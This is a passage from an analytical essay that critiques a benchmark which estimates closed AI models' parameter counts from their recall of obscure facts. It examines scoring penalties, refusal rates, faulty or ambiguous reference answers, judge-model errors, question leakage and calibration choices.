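Sturb and LawrenceC removed the floor and dropped the probes they had flagged as ambiguous or wrong. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and the estimate for Opus 4.7 fell from 4.0 trillion to 1.1 trillion. Removing the floor accounts for most of the change. When Li recalculated with the original probes, removing the floor alone lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 in its ordinary mode from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion.

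Their 90% interval for GPT-5.5's size runs from about 256 billion to 8.3 trillion parameters, and they don't present 1.5 trillion as the true figure. They regard the drop as evidence that the method is unreliable and depends heavily on scoring choices. They are right, because the corrected scores aren't clearly better at estimating sizes that are public. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters. Li's April line put it at 3.1 trillion, about three times too high, and the corrected line put it at 680 billion, about a third too low. Kimi K2.5 was also a landmark model, which raises its score on T5. For DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion, the estimates were 589 billion and 564 billion. Removing the floor made the scores match Li's description of them, but it also made the line fit the known models less closely.

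Li accepted the criticism. In his reply he listed twelve combinations of penalty, floor and choice of calibration models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He wrote that he should have reported a range instead of a single number, and that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

### What changes with the penalty

The July revision sets λ = 0, so tier scores can't fall below zero and the floor makes no difference. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is then 4.7 trillion, and Li's 90% interval, a factor of 3.2 either way, gives a range of roughly 1.5 to 15 trillion.

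The new rule can't explain much of why the April estimate halved. Under the old rule, with λ = −1 and the floor, the April data gave 8.8 trillion for GPT-5.5, and the July data gives 4.9 trillion for the same mode. Setting λ = 0 on the April data lowered the estimate only to 7.6 trillion. Most of the fall must come from other changes between the versions, including a cleaned set of probes and a slightly different group of calibration models. The estimates remain sensitive to those choices even when the scoring rule has nothing to adjust.

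Li publishes estimates for several penalties, calculated from the same stored replies. The table gives them in trillions of parameters. The floor applies to all the scores except those in the last column.

| λ | Break-even confidence | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.54 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| −0.25 | 20% | 0.76 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
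| −0.5 | 33% | 0.92 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| −1 | 50% | 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| −2 | 67% | 1.5 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 0.97 |

With no penalty (λ = 0), GPT-4.1 appears four times as large as Opus 4.7, at 2.2 trillion compared with 538 billion. At λ = −1 both estimates are 1.2 trillion, and at λ = −2 Opus 4.7 is slightly ahead. Fable 5 overtakes GPT-5.5 with a penalty as small as −0.25. The ordering of these models in Li's table therefore depends on the penalty, although he says that changing it preserves the ordering.

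The estimate for Opus 4.7 rises because the models that define the calibration line give more wrong answers and lose more points. The rise isn't credit for knowledge Opus 4.7 withheld, since a penalty can only lower a model's score or leave it unchanged. A cautious model's estimate would rise in the same way even if it knew none of the facts it declined to give. GPT-4.1's estimate falls because it answers nearly everything, even though its right answers are the same at every penalty.

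### Is λ = 0 the right choice?

Li's main argument for λ = 0 is that it leaves nothing to adjust. He calculates that someone who could choose both the penalty and the floor could inflate the estimates for frontier models by a factor of 3 to 5. He prefers "the estimator a reader cannot tune toward a desired answer", and would accept a penalty only if it made the calibration line fit materially better, but he judges that it doesn't. The score is also easy to interpret, as the share of probes that the model answered correctly.

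A tester who picks the penalty λ by how well the line fits open-weight models, as Li first did, is tuning it on models that mostly guess. The closed models it is then applied to often decline to answer, so a good fit on open-weight models is weak evidence that the penalty suits closed ones.

But λ = 0 favours models that answer everything, because it scores a refusal as if the model didn't know the answer and gives full credit for lucky guesses. Li warns that the estimates for models that refuse a lot are lower bounds, which a mild penalty would raise, but readers can easily miss this warning in a ranked table. A reader who sees Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion will probably conclude that GPT-4.1 is larger, and the data doesn't support that.

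The range for Opus 4.7 is so wide that its score establishes little about its size. It got 67.6% right, and the probes it declined could add as many as 27 points. On the λ = 0 line, that difference corresponds to a factor of about 50, so the upper end would be 28 trillion parameters, far beyond any model used to fit the line. A more realistic limit comes from assuming that Opus 4.7 could have answered as many probes as GPT-5.5, which declines very few. That limit is 4.7 trillion parameters, nearly nine times the published estimate, before allowing for the line's factor-of-three uncertainty.

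For measuring knowledge, λ = 0 is still the better default, as long as the tester publishes the refusal rate and the range next to the score and makes a small correction for lucky guesses on each type of question. A larger penalty would make cautious models look better, but the size of the improvement would depend on how often other models guess wrongly, not on how many facts the cautious models withheld. The tester can only count those withheld facts by getting answers to the declined probes.

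## How are the wording and the reference answers checked?

Scoring rules can't correct for a probe whose reference answer is wrong or whose wording fits two different subjects. Both faults are more common among obscure questions. Many sources give the capital of Norway, so a mistake in one is easy to spot, but the founding year of a small college may appear only in a database entry and an encyclopedia article, and one may be copied from the other. An obscure subject is also more likely to share its name with something better known.

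Selecting for difficulty then raises the share of faulty probes. Li put a probe in T7, the top tier, when all six landmark models missed it. If the reference answer is wrong, a landmark that knows the fact is marked wrong, so even a familiar fact looks extremely obscure. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate probes have wrong reference answers and another 150 ask for facts that no landmark knows. Nearly all of those 200 will land in the top tier, so about a quarter of that tier will be faulty, compared with 5% of the candidates.

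Ambiguous wording is a bigger problem when the model is cautious. One of Li's early questions was "In what year was Putnam founded?" He meant the town in Connecticut, but there is also a Putnam County in Florida. A model that answers nearly everything will pick one, and may pick the right one. A cautious model may decline even if it knows both dates, and the tester can't tell whether it declined because it didn't know the answer.

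The probes about computer scientists carry the most risk, because they invite the model to admit ignorance. Sixteen of the names in T7 turned out not to belong to computer scientists. OpenAlex listed someone under each name, but in another field, such as chemistry or virology. Declining to answer was the best possible reply to these probes, but it scored zero, so Li replaced all sixteen.

### What goes wrong

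Li went through the Wikidata probes in the hard tiers and sorted the faults by cause. Some are errors in Wikidata itself, which still listed Los Gatos as Roku's headquarters after the company moved to San Jose in 2019. A model with current knowledge would therefore be marked wrong, and one trained on older text would be marked right. In other cases, the Wikidata field doesn't quite match the question. For example, the "creator" listed for the sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* was Susse Frères, the foundry that cast it in bronze, rather than Giacometti.

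Code can extract the wrong answer from a correct database. For the George Eastman Museum, Li's program took 1905, the year of the building, although Wikidata gives 1947 as the year the museum began. Some institutions have no single founding date. Sturb and LawrenceC give the example of Oxford, where there is evidence of teaching in 1096 but the royal charter dates from 1248.

Shared names were the most common fault. Besides Putnam, the set included questions about St. Lawrence University in Kampala, which has a more famous namesake in New York, and paintings called "Madonna and Child", a title that dozens of works share. Adding a qualifier such as the state or the year usually fixes this, as long as it doesn't give away the answer.

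Questions about disputed territory are harder to fix by rewording. Wikidata listed Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, as part of Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it. A model might decline that question because the answer is contested, not because it lacks the facts, so Li dropped the probe.

Other questions have several right answers. The Cinémathèque de Tanger had three founders, and Li's remedy is to instruct the judge model to accept any of them. That works for the founders, but he also counts a question about the film *Twenty-Four Eyes* as having several right answers. By his own account, Wikidata credited the screenplay to Sakae Tsuboi, who wrote the novel, when the screenwriter was the director, Keisuke Kinoshita. The reference answer is therefore wrong, and accepting both names would reward a mistake.

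Faults in wording also occur outside the Wikidata probes, even in the easy tiers. A T1 probe asks for the year of "the Siege of Vienna by the Ottomans that was repelled", with 1683 as the reference answer. But the Ottomans also besieged Vienna in 1529 and failed. DeepSeek V3.2 answered 1529 and was marked wrong, then answered 1683 with thinking switched on. Li acknowledges that both sieges fit the description but still presents this as thinking correcting a hallucination, though it is a better example of a bad question.

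In another probe, the question was which Japanese poet "wrote" the *Hyakunin Isshu*, an anthology of a hundred poems by a hundred poets. Claude Sonnet 4 described the anthology correctly but said it didn't know who had compiled it. With thinking on, it named the compiler, Fujiwara no Teika. The wrong verb may have had nothing to do with the refusal, but "compiled" would have been just as easy to write and would have removed one possible explanation.

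### Which kinds of fact are reliable?

While looking for replacement probes, Li checked Wikidata's answers against other web sources. The next table gives the share that passed, by the kind of fact asked for.

| Fact | Pass rate | Usual problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | None found |
| Founding year | about 95% | Code read the wrong date |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | Disputed territory |
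| Director of a film | 67–100% | Several films with the same title |
| Founder of an organisation | 75% | Another organisation listed instead of a person |
| Sculptor | about 70% | Foundry listed instead of the artist |
| Painter | about 70% | Nearly every title shared with other paintings |
| Screenwriter | 50% | Author of the original story listed |
| Headquarters | 25% | Out of date |

These rates come from very few checks. Li puts the total at about 120, but according to his appendix the ranking combines four rounds of checking, which covered 93 candidates by his own counts. That is roughly ten for each kind of fact. Even if all ten checks succeed, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). So the table is good evidence that questions about headquarters are less reliable than questions about rivers, but it can't establish that river questions are free of errors.

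The ranking did help with later choices. In two rounds, Li used only the kinds of fact that had done best so far, and 29 of the 30 candidates he checked passed. In the other five rounds with published counts, 79 of 119 passed, or 66%. A tester can therefore avoid many errors by choosing the right kind of fact before checking any answers.

It is less clear how thoroughly Li checked the probes he kept. He writes that he cross-checked every Wikidata probe in T5 to T7. His composition table lists 341 probes in that group, but he reports only about 120 manual checks in the whole repair. These figures are inconsistent unless software did most of the checking. The repair led to 119 changes: 64 reworded questions, 51 replacements and 4 corrected answers. Li had already finished it when Sturb and LawrenceC examined the April version, and they still found many faults.

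### Two searches for shared names

Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400 probes as ambiguous or wrong (their counts by source add up to 133). Li then ran his own search for the July revision and flagged 89.

| Source of the probe | Probes | Flagged by Sturb and LawrenceC | Flagged by Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 345 | 86 | 59 |
| Wikidata | 557 | 45 | 29 |
| Handwritten or from earlier versions | 97 | 2 | 1 |
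| Written by GPT-5 | 401 | 0 | 0 |

The gap comes mostly from different definitions of a shared name. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged a computer scientist if OpenAlex listed at least two people with that name and 50 or more citations each. Li required the namesake to have at least 100 citations and to work at a different institution. For Wikidata, Sturb and LawrenceC flagged any name that three or more entries shared. Li flagged names shared by as few as two entries, but only if the entries were of the same type and the question had no qualifier.

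Li's rule for Wikidata seems better. A question about the town of Putnam in Connecticut is clear no matter how many other Putnams exist, but a rule that only counts names would flag it. His higher bar for researchers is harder to defend. Candidates for T7 had only 10 to 50 citations, so a namesake with 80 could easily be better known. But these questions all specify computer science, so a namesake in chemistry shouldn't cause much confusion, and neither rule accounts for the namesake's field. The true number of ambiguous researcher probes could be above 86 or below 59.

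Both searches also miss a shared name when OpenAlex has merged the two people into one record, and counting namesakes can't reveal a wrong answer. Sturb and LawrenceC found their two faulty handwritten probes by reading the ones on which models did much worse than expected for their tier. One asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, where newer surveys favour Saka Haphong over the reference answer, Keokradong. The other asked when the Mongolian People's Revolutionary Party was founded, for which sources give either 1920 or 1921. They didn't have time to check the answer to every Wikidata question.

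Removing the 89 probes improved Li's calibration line slightly. R², the share of the variation in scores that model size accounts for, rose from 0.900 to 0.910, and the 90% interval narrowed from a factor of 3.45 either way to 3.20. Estimates for individual frontier models moved by less than 5%, far less than when the scoring rule changed. Li concludes that the ambiguous probes had added noise, and he is probably right. A firmer test would delete a random set of 89 probes from the same tiers, repeat this many times with new sets, and count how often the fit improves as much.

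A small effect on the line doesn't mean a small effect on cautious models, because the models behind the line mostly guess rather than refuse. A more informative test would compare how often Claude Opus 4.8 declines flagged and unflagged researcher probes within one tier. If it declines the flagged ones much more often, ambiguity accounts for some of its caution. Anyone could make this comparison, since Li has released every model's replies.

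### A corrected answer needs a new tier

Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, but Wikipedia gives 2017, which Li adopted. Any landmark model that had answered 2017 had been marked wrong, so he ran the corrected probes through all six landmarks again. All five corrected probes moved from T7 to T5, though elsewhere he counts four corrections. Kimi K2.5 could recall facts that no landmark had seemed able to recall.

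Five probes are a small sample, but they all moved in the direction we would expect if wrong reference answers collect in the top tier. Leaving those answers in place would have made T7 look harder than it is and penalised the models that knew the facts, but not those that declined or guessed at random.

Changing the wording has a similar effect. When Li added qualifiers to candidates for T7, about 30% dropped to T5. About 5% gave inconsistent results, where a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one didn't, and only about 65% stayed hard enough to use in T6 or T7. Some of the original difficulty evidently came from ambiguity about the question's subject. A tier applies only to the exact question and answer that were tested, so a tester who edits either has to assign the tier again.

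Models' replies can also help to find wrong reference answers. Models from different developers rarely make the same mistake about an obscure fact, so when they agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference should be suspected first. For example, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave matching answers on about 8 of the 21 probes in T5 and T6 that both got wrong. Li treats this as a possible sign of shared training data and says it needs follow-up. A wrong reference answer or a question with two valid answers would produce the same pattern, and looking up the facts could rule that out.

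Agreement between models should prompt a check, but it doesn't show that an answer is right, because many models learn from the same web pages and may repeat the same error. Those pages include Wikipedia's, so the landmarks' agreement with Wikipedia on Makran Medical College doesn't prove that 2017 is right.

### Cleaning an existing benchmark

A tester who starts from a published set of questions has to do similar work. *SimpleQA Verified* describes how its authors themselves cut the original SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They thought the raters who wrote the original questions had poor incentives and that the set had not been filtered enough afterwards. After each step, they recalculated Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score.

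| Step | Removed | Left | F-score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep source documents unique | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove very similar questions | 431 | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect web publishers' choices | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Reconcile conflicting sources | 145 | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Leave more room for improvement | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

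Most of the cuts were for reasons other than wrong answers. Repetition matters because ten questions drawn from one document are closer to one test of whether the model learned that document than to ten separate tests.

The step that bears most directly on reference answers removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%), which is a lot for a widely used benchmark. It also raised the F-score more than any other step. If we treat the F-score as a simple average, Gemini scored about 35% on the removed questions and 56.5% on those that remained. Conflicting sources would explain the difference if Gemini often gave an answer that one source supports but the reference answer contradicts. The removed questions may also have been harder, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the scores alone.

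Reconciling the sources before adjusting the difficulty was also sensible. If the authors had started by keeping the questions that models fail, they would have kept a larger share of the faulty ones. Li assigned tiers first and audited the hard ones later, so he had to repeat the tier assignment after making corrections.

Reading every item takes a lot of work, but a model can pick out the ones people most need to check. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes this approach for collections of statements labelled as supported or unsupported. A judge model first picked out examples whose labels looked wrong or debatable. Five of the authors then checked these by hand, with two people reading the reasoning for each example, deciding whether it was correct and noting any debatable points. They corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate dataset instead of discarding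 them. Keeping ambiguous questions would also be useful to a tester studying caution, because they would show how much a model's refusal rate rises when a question is unclear. The method is less reliable for obscure facts, because a judge model without access to sources may not know the answer either.

### Checking one probe

The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort and leave assigning the tier until the question and answer are settled. They combine the steps that worked above with a few that would have caught the faults those steps missed.

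1. Write down exactly which subject and which fact the probe is about, including the subject's database identifier. For the George Eastman Museum, this means recording that the question concerns the start of the museum and not the construction of the building.

2. Look up the answer in at least two sources that didn't copy from each other, one of them as close to the subject as possible, such as the institution's own records. If they disagree and nothing settles the matter, drop the probe.

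3. Search for other subjects with the same name. If there are any, add a qualifier that doesn't reveal the answer, or choose another subject.

4. List every answer that deserves full marks, such as each of three co-founders. Drop questions about disputed territory, and put a date in any question whose answer can change, such as the location of a headquarters.

5. Give the question, without the answer, to someone who hasn't worked on it. Ask what it refers to and what kind of answer would satisfy it. If that person sees two readings, rewrite the question and return to step 2.

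6. Run the landmark models and assign the tier.

7. Read the replies as well as the marks. Look up the fact again if models from different developers agree on a "wrong" answer, if weak models do better than strong ones, or if a model declines because it can't tell which subject the question means.

8. After any change to the question or the answer, discard the old tier and repeat steps 6 and 7.

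## How can one tell that the finished set measures knowledge and not willingness to answer?

A set of clear questions with correct reference answers can still rank models by how readily they answer. To check for this, a tester needs cases that separate knowledge from willingness, such as models whose sizes are public, a single model run at two levels of caution, and questions about things that don't exist. Faults in the marking or the run can look like ignorance or caution, so they need checks too.

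### Models of known size

If larger models hold more rare facts, scores should rise with size. Li fitted a straight line to 93 open-weight models:

*A* = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ *N*,

where *A* is the share of probes answered correctly, averaged over the seven tiers, and *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Turning the formula round gives an estimate of size from a score:

*N* = 10^((*A* − 0.242) / 0.159).

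A model that gets 60% right, for example, comes out at about 180 billion parameters.

Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). A line may fit the models it was based on better than new ones, so Li also left out each model in turn, refitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the missing model's size. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, 72% within a factor of 2, and 86% within a factor of 3. The 90% interval is a factor of 3.2 either way.

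That is good evidence that the probes separate small models from large ones. It is weaker evidence about two models of similar size, because the 93 models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and a wide range makes a high R² easier to get. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text and are mostly large, R² is 0.67, although the typical error is about the same. A good fit with size also doesn't prove that a test measures only knowledge, because MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that mixes knowledge with reasoning, tracks size too. Over the same 30 models, R² is 0.705 for MMLU and 0.886 for Li's probes.

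The choice of models matters more here. Li left out models that refused excessively or that later training had damaged. His separate analysis of release dates covers 100 open models, apparently including some of the ones he left out, and its R² is only 0.815. Size leaves about twice as much of the variation unexplained there as in the fit that excluded those models.

His full results show that heavy refusal lowers the size estimate. They include 28 runs of open models with at least 300 billion parameters. In six of those runs, the model declined more than 60% of T5 (again counting any response that was neither right nor wrong as declined), and the estimate was a third of the true size or less. The most extreme case is Nex-N1, a 671-billion-parameter model built, as its full name implies, on DeepSeek V3.1. It declined about 99% of T5, and its estimated size was 8 billion. The estimates for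 the other 22 runs were between 0.6 and 3 times the true size, except for MiniMax M1, which got a third of even the T1 probes wrong.

This pattern doesn't prove that the six models were withholding facts they had learned, because an honest large model that had learned few rare facts would also score low and decline often. Under either explanation, the line is unreliable for models that refuse often.

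A low estimate can also have nothing to do with refusals. Li writes that the estimate for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, came out at 0.17 of its size. (His results table gives 0.3, or 35 billion, which is what the current line yields for its score.) The low estimate seems to reflect weaker recall rather than the heavy refusal Li suggests. Scout declined almost none of T3 and got 25% of it wrong, and on T4 it gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. The smaller Llama 3.3 70B got 71% of T4 right, compared with Scout's 45%.

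The line also has only two calibration points above a trillion parameters, by Li's count, so an estimate of several trillion extends it well past the data.

The fit shows that scores correlate with size among models that mostly answer, so it is weak evidence about cautious closed models, which behave like the ones Li removed. A fairer procedure would set a limit on the refusal rate in advance, apply it to both open and closed models, and give no size estimate for any model that exceeds it.

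### The same parameters, two levels of caution

A more direct test compares two versions of a model that have the same parameters but decline to answer at different rates. Both store the same facts, so a sound measurement should give them similar scores. Switching thinking on or off produces such pairs, and Li's results include several. The size estimates below come from his tables or from applying his line to the score.

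| Model | Thinking | T5 right (%) | T5 wrong (%) | T5 declined (%) | Total score | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 34 | 2 | 64 | 60.1 | 181 billion |
| | on | 84 | 12 | 4 | 77.3 | 2.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | off | 25 | 1 | 74 | 56.1 | 100 billion |
| | on | 71 | 6 | 23 | 70.7 | 850 billion |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 77 | 8 | 15 | 72.6 | 1.1 trillion |
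| | on | 48 | 2 | 50 | 61.6 | 225 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | off | 78 | 15 | 7 | 74.8 | 1.5 trillion |
| | on | 71 | 20 | 9 | 73.0 | 1.2 trillion |

The first three models fail the test badly. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in both modes, but with thinking off its estimated size is about a ninth of that, well below the 284 billion parameters of the smaller V4 Flash.

In each of the three pairs, the mode that declined less often scored 11 to 17 points higher. V4 Flash declined about equally often in both modes, and its score hardly changed. Thinking can help a model recall facts, but that doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with thinking off.

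In each pair, more than 80% of the extra answers were also right. Per 100 T5 probes, turning thinking on added 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones for V4 Pro, and 46 right and 5 wrong for Opus 4.1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turning thinking off added 29 right answers and 6 wrong ones. This is strong evidence that these models could have answered many of the questions they declined, though some of the gain for V4 Pro and Opus 4.1 may come from better recall.

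The test works only on pairs whose refusal rates differ a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1 with thinking off and 70.6 with it on, but its refusal rates on T5 were also close, at 19% in one mode and 24% in the other. The two scores would therefore agree whether the set measured knowledge or willingness.

### Shared mistakes as evidence of shared parameters

Two modes of one model obviously share parameters, but two releases may not. Li's comparison of wrong answers, mentioned earlier, is meant to tell. For two models and the 400 probes in T5 and T6, he calculates

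shared-mistake rate = (probes where both give the same wrong answer) / (probes where both give a wrong answer).

Among pairs of models from different developers with at least ten probes that both got wrong, the median rate of identical wrong answers is zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro share 56% of their mistakes. Li treats a rate of 30% or more as a sign of the same underlying model, if the two models' right answers also overlap heavily. He reads 10–30% as a sign of further training on a common ancestor, and less than 10% as a sign of a new training run.

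The clearest success is the pair Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which gave the same wrong answer on 8 of 9 probes. Anthropic describes 4.1 as an update to Opus 4. Even so, Opus 4.1 scored 5 points higher with thinking off, and it declined about 74% of T5 questions, compared with 85% for Opus 4. This is a small example of two models that a sound set should have scored alike.

The test can miss shared parameters. NVIDIA built Nemotron-70B on Llama 3.1 70B, and when at least one of the two got a probe right, both did 81% of the time. But their shared-mistake rate is 8%, which on its own would suggest separate training. Li attributes the low rate to further training that changed how Nemotron words its wrong answers. The test can also give false alarms. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shares 36–50% of its mistakes with models from four other developers, which can't all be its parent. Li suspects that Baidu trained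 it on text from several of them.

Refusals cause a different problem, because they leave no wrong answer to compare. Opus 4 gave wrong answers to only about 1% of T5 and 4% of T6, or roughly 10 probes out of 400, so any comparison involving it rests on at most about ten cases. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the count is 15, none of them shared. Zero in 15 would be very unlikely if the true rate of sharing were 30%, but it is compatible with a rate as high as 18% (at 95% confidence), so Opus 4.7 could still have come from further training of 4.6.

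The test is therefore weakest for the models that a study of caution needs to pair up. Asking the models for their best guesses on the probes they declined would help, since each wrong guess is another mistake to compare.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Nobody can know the founding year of a town that somebody made up. If a model supplies one, the answer shows willingness alone.

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 invented subjects from pieces of real ones. To make technical terms, they spliced words together and put the results into existing phrases, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". To name events and other things, they joined a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner". They then searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2 trillion fragments of text, and discarded any that appeared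 there. They used each remaining name in questions about whether the thing exists, what it is, when it dates from and where it is found.

Six widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to the full set. Gemma 3 12B gave an answer that treated the subject as real 73% of the time, Mistral 7B 34% and Llama 3.1 8B 7%. The models gave such answers 16% of the time on average when asked directly whether the thing exists, and 33% of the time when asked what it means. Models are evidently more willing to answer a question that takes the subject's existence for granted, as nearly all obscure factual questions do.

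Jung and Gonen also asked about real subjects, some common (at least 500 matches in Dolma) and some rare (at most 15). They compared refusal rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of subject. The refusal rate for invented subjects correlated at 0.755 with that for rare subjects, but only at 0.322 with that for common ones. The models that declined invented subjects most often, such as Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more questions about common ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use invented subjects in place of rare ones to study how models behave.

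That conclusion needs care in a test of knowledge, because a correlation shows that the two rates rise and fall together, not that they are equal. If models treated rare and invented subjects identically, that would mean they knew nothing about the rare ones. The difference between the two rates suggests that they know something about them.

A tester can apply this idea by adding questions about invented subjects to the set. Suppose that a model answers a share *f* of these questions and is just as willing to answer questions about real facts it doesn't know. Ignoring lucky guesses, *W* wrong answers then imply about *W* / *f* unknown facts. The hypothetical model B from earlier gave 43 right answers and 2 wrong ones and declined 55. If it answered 5% of the invented questions, its 2 wrong answers would imply 40 unknown facts. That leaves 60 known facts, of which it withheld 17, the true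 figure in that example.

With real models the estimate will be much rougher. B's 2 wrong answers could easily have been 0 or 5, which would have put the number of unknown facts at 0 or 100. Real names are also more likely to look familiar, which makes a model answer. Gemma 3 12B gave dates for 77% of the invented events and other named things, but answered 90% of Li's T6 wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dates for 37%, but answered 18% of T6 wrongly with thinking off and 56% with it on. A rate from one test can't be applied to another, so the questions about invented subjects have to use the same wording, instructions and mode as the real probes.

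The invented items also have to be believable. Human raters found the benchmark's invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones, but rated its invented events and other named things as less specific. A model may reject "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital" because the phrase is garbled. An invented town in York County, Maine, would better match the probe about Eliot, as long as the tester checks that no such town exists.

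### Errors in the marking

Hedged replies are the hardest to mark. *SimpleQA Verified* counts them as attempts if they settle on one answer, but Li's rules for the computer scientist probes define a refusal as a reply that says "I don't know", "expresses uncertainty, or declines". A strict judge model could therefore record "I'm not sure, but I think he works on distributed systems" as a refusal even if it is right. Jung and Gonen's judge also counts a sufficiently doubtful guess as abstaining. Because cautious models hedge more, these rules can make a difference in tone look like a difference in knowledge. A tester can avoid this by recording separately whether each reply expresses doubt and whether its answer is right.

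A model can also decline a question and still make false claims in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model had abstained and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Web checks showed that 11 of those 23 contained false or invented information.

Li puts the error rate of his judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, at 0.1–0.2% after a manual audit. Establishing a rate that low takes a very large sample, since 1,000 hand-checked replies would contain only one or two mistakes. The judge's errors may also favour some developers. The independent re-analysis of the April version found that Claude models earned full marks on the computer scientist probes about 16 percentage points more often than the median developer's models. It suggested that the judge might be giving them higher marks because they tend to list more supporting detail.

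Jung and Gonen tested their judge more formally, on 120 replies that four people, including one author, had also marked. The judge agreed with the other markers about as well as each person did. This supports the judge's broad split between answering and abstaining, but 120 replies spread across a wide range of models are too few to show much about any single model.

A hand check should sample each model's right, wrong and declined replies separately, and the checkers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. It should include extra replies that were marked as declined but contain a name or a year, because these are the most likely to contain a hidden answer. Even if 200 such replies contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%.

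### Failed requests that look like caution

When a request to an online model failed, Li's April code passed an empty reply to the judge, which recorded a refusal. During the re-analysis, one of the two people reproducing his results ran out of credit with the service that supplied the models. GPT-4o mini then appeared to refuse every question from T4 onwards, and they had to trace the cause by hand.

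Replies cut off by a length limit can also be mistaken for caution. In Jung and Gonen's tests, when asked where an invented term came from, gpt-oss-20b finished only 25% of its replies within the limit on its medium thinking setting, and almost none on high. They calculated its rates from finished replies only. Counting the unfinished ones as refusals would have made the model look extremely cautious.

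Missing replies can sometimes be detected from published scores. Li gives each model's average over the seven tiers and its share of all probes answered correctly. The tiers are nearly equal in size, so the two figures should almost agree, and for most models they differ by little more than a point. For Ling-2.6-flash, they are 53.0% and 75.1%, and no right or wrong answers are recorded for T7. A gap that large can occur only if the second figure includes far fewer hard probes than easy ones, so most of the model's hard-tier replies are probably missing. The gap is about 6 points for dozens of other models, including Grok-4 and Qwen3 235B, which suggests that they were also missing some hard probes.

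The gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking off is nearly 5 points, so its apparent caution should be checked. Random failures would lower the attempt rate but leave accuracy on attempts unchanged. On T6, accuracy on attempts was about 67% with thinking off and 53% with it on, which looks more like real selectivity. The stored replies could show which explanation is right. To prevent the problem, the program should save failed and unfinished replies in a separate category and ask those questions again.

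### Repeated runs and leaked questions

Li ran each model only once, so his results don't show how much scores vary between runs. Several runs would show whether a small difference between models is real, and which probes a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes declines. Those probes are direct evidence of withheld knowledge, as long as the model answers them correctly more often than it would by guessing.

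Repeating the run doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. With about 190 usable probes in a tier, that uncertainty is about 7 points either way for a score near 50%.

Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, raising their scores without improving their general knowledge. Li's paper says in its limitations section that the probes should stay private, but its conclusion announces their release along with every model's replies. Anyone using the set now should assume that new models may have been trained on it.

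Li points out that his procedure can produce new probes about different subjects in a few hours. A tester could keep these private and compare each new model's results on the private and published probes within a tier. If older models score the same on both sets and a new model does better on the published one, leakage is the likely cause. The tester could also include a few invented subjects with invented answers in the published set. A model that returns one of those answers has almost certainly learned from that set.

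### Inflated landmarks and narrow subjects

The models used to set the tiers can't be fairly scored on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 94% on T6 to 11% on T7 comes from the sorting, because its own answers decided which tier a probe went into. Li put 200 probes in each, so Gemini's combined score on the two tiers would be close to 50% regardless of its knowledge.

Models related to a landmark may benefit too, and Li leaves all the Gemini 3 models out of his size estimates. He keeps the five open landmarks in the calibration, arguing that the fit holds up when he leaves out each model in turn. A cleaner method would sort the probes with one group of models and report results only for other models.

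The hard tiers also cover a narrow range of subjects. Of the 600 probes in T5 to T7, 259 (43%) are about computer scientists. Before Li's repair, every Wikidata probe in T6 and T7 was about a founding year. The Wikidata probes in those two tiers now cover 16 kinds of fact.

The mix of questions matters because models do much better on some kinds than on others. On average, models recognised 57% of the information retrieval researchers (though there were only seven) and 18% of the computer architecture researchers. They gave the founding years of journals correctly about 20 percentage points more often than the journals' coverage on Wikipedia would predict, and the founding years of places 31 points less often than predicted. Li's explanation for the journals is that every citation of an article repeats details about the journal. A model trained heavily on academic papers could therefore score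 higher on this set without storing more facts overall.

A tester can check this by scoring every model separately on each kind of question. If the computer scientist probes and the Wikidata probes rank the models in the same order, the set probably measures something general. Size estimates depend more on the choice of questions than rankings do. In his reply to the re-analysis, Li noted that using only the Wikidata probes raised the April estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 41 trillion parameters to 163 trillion.

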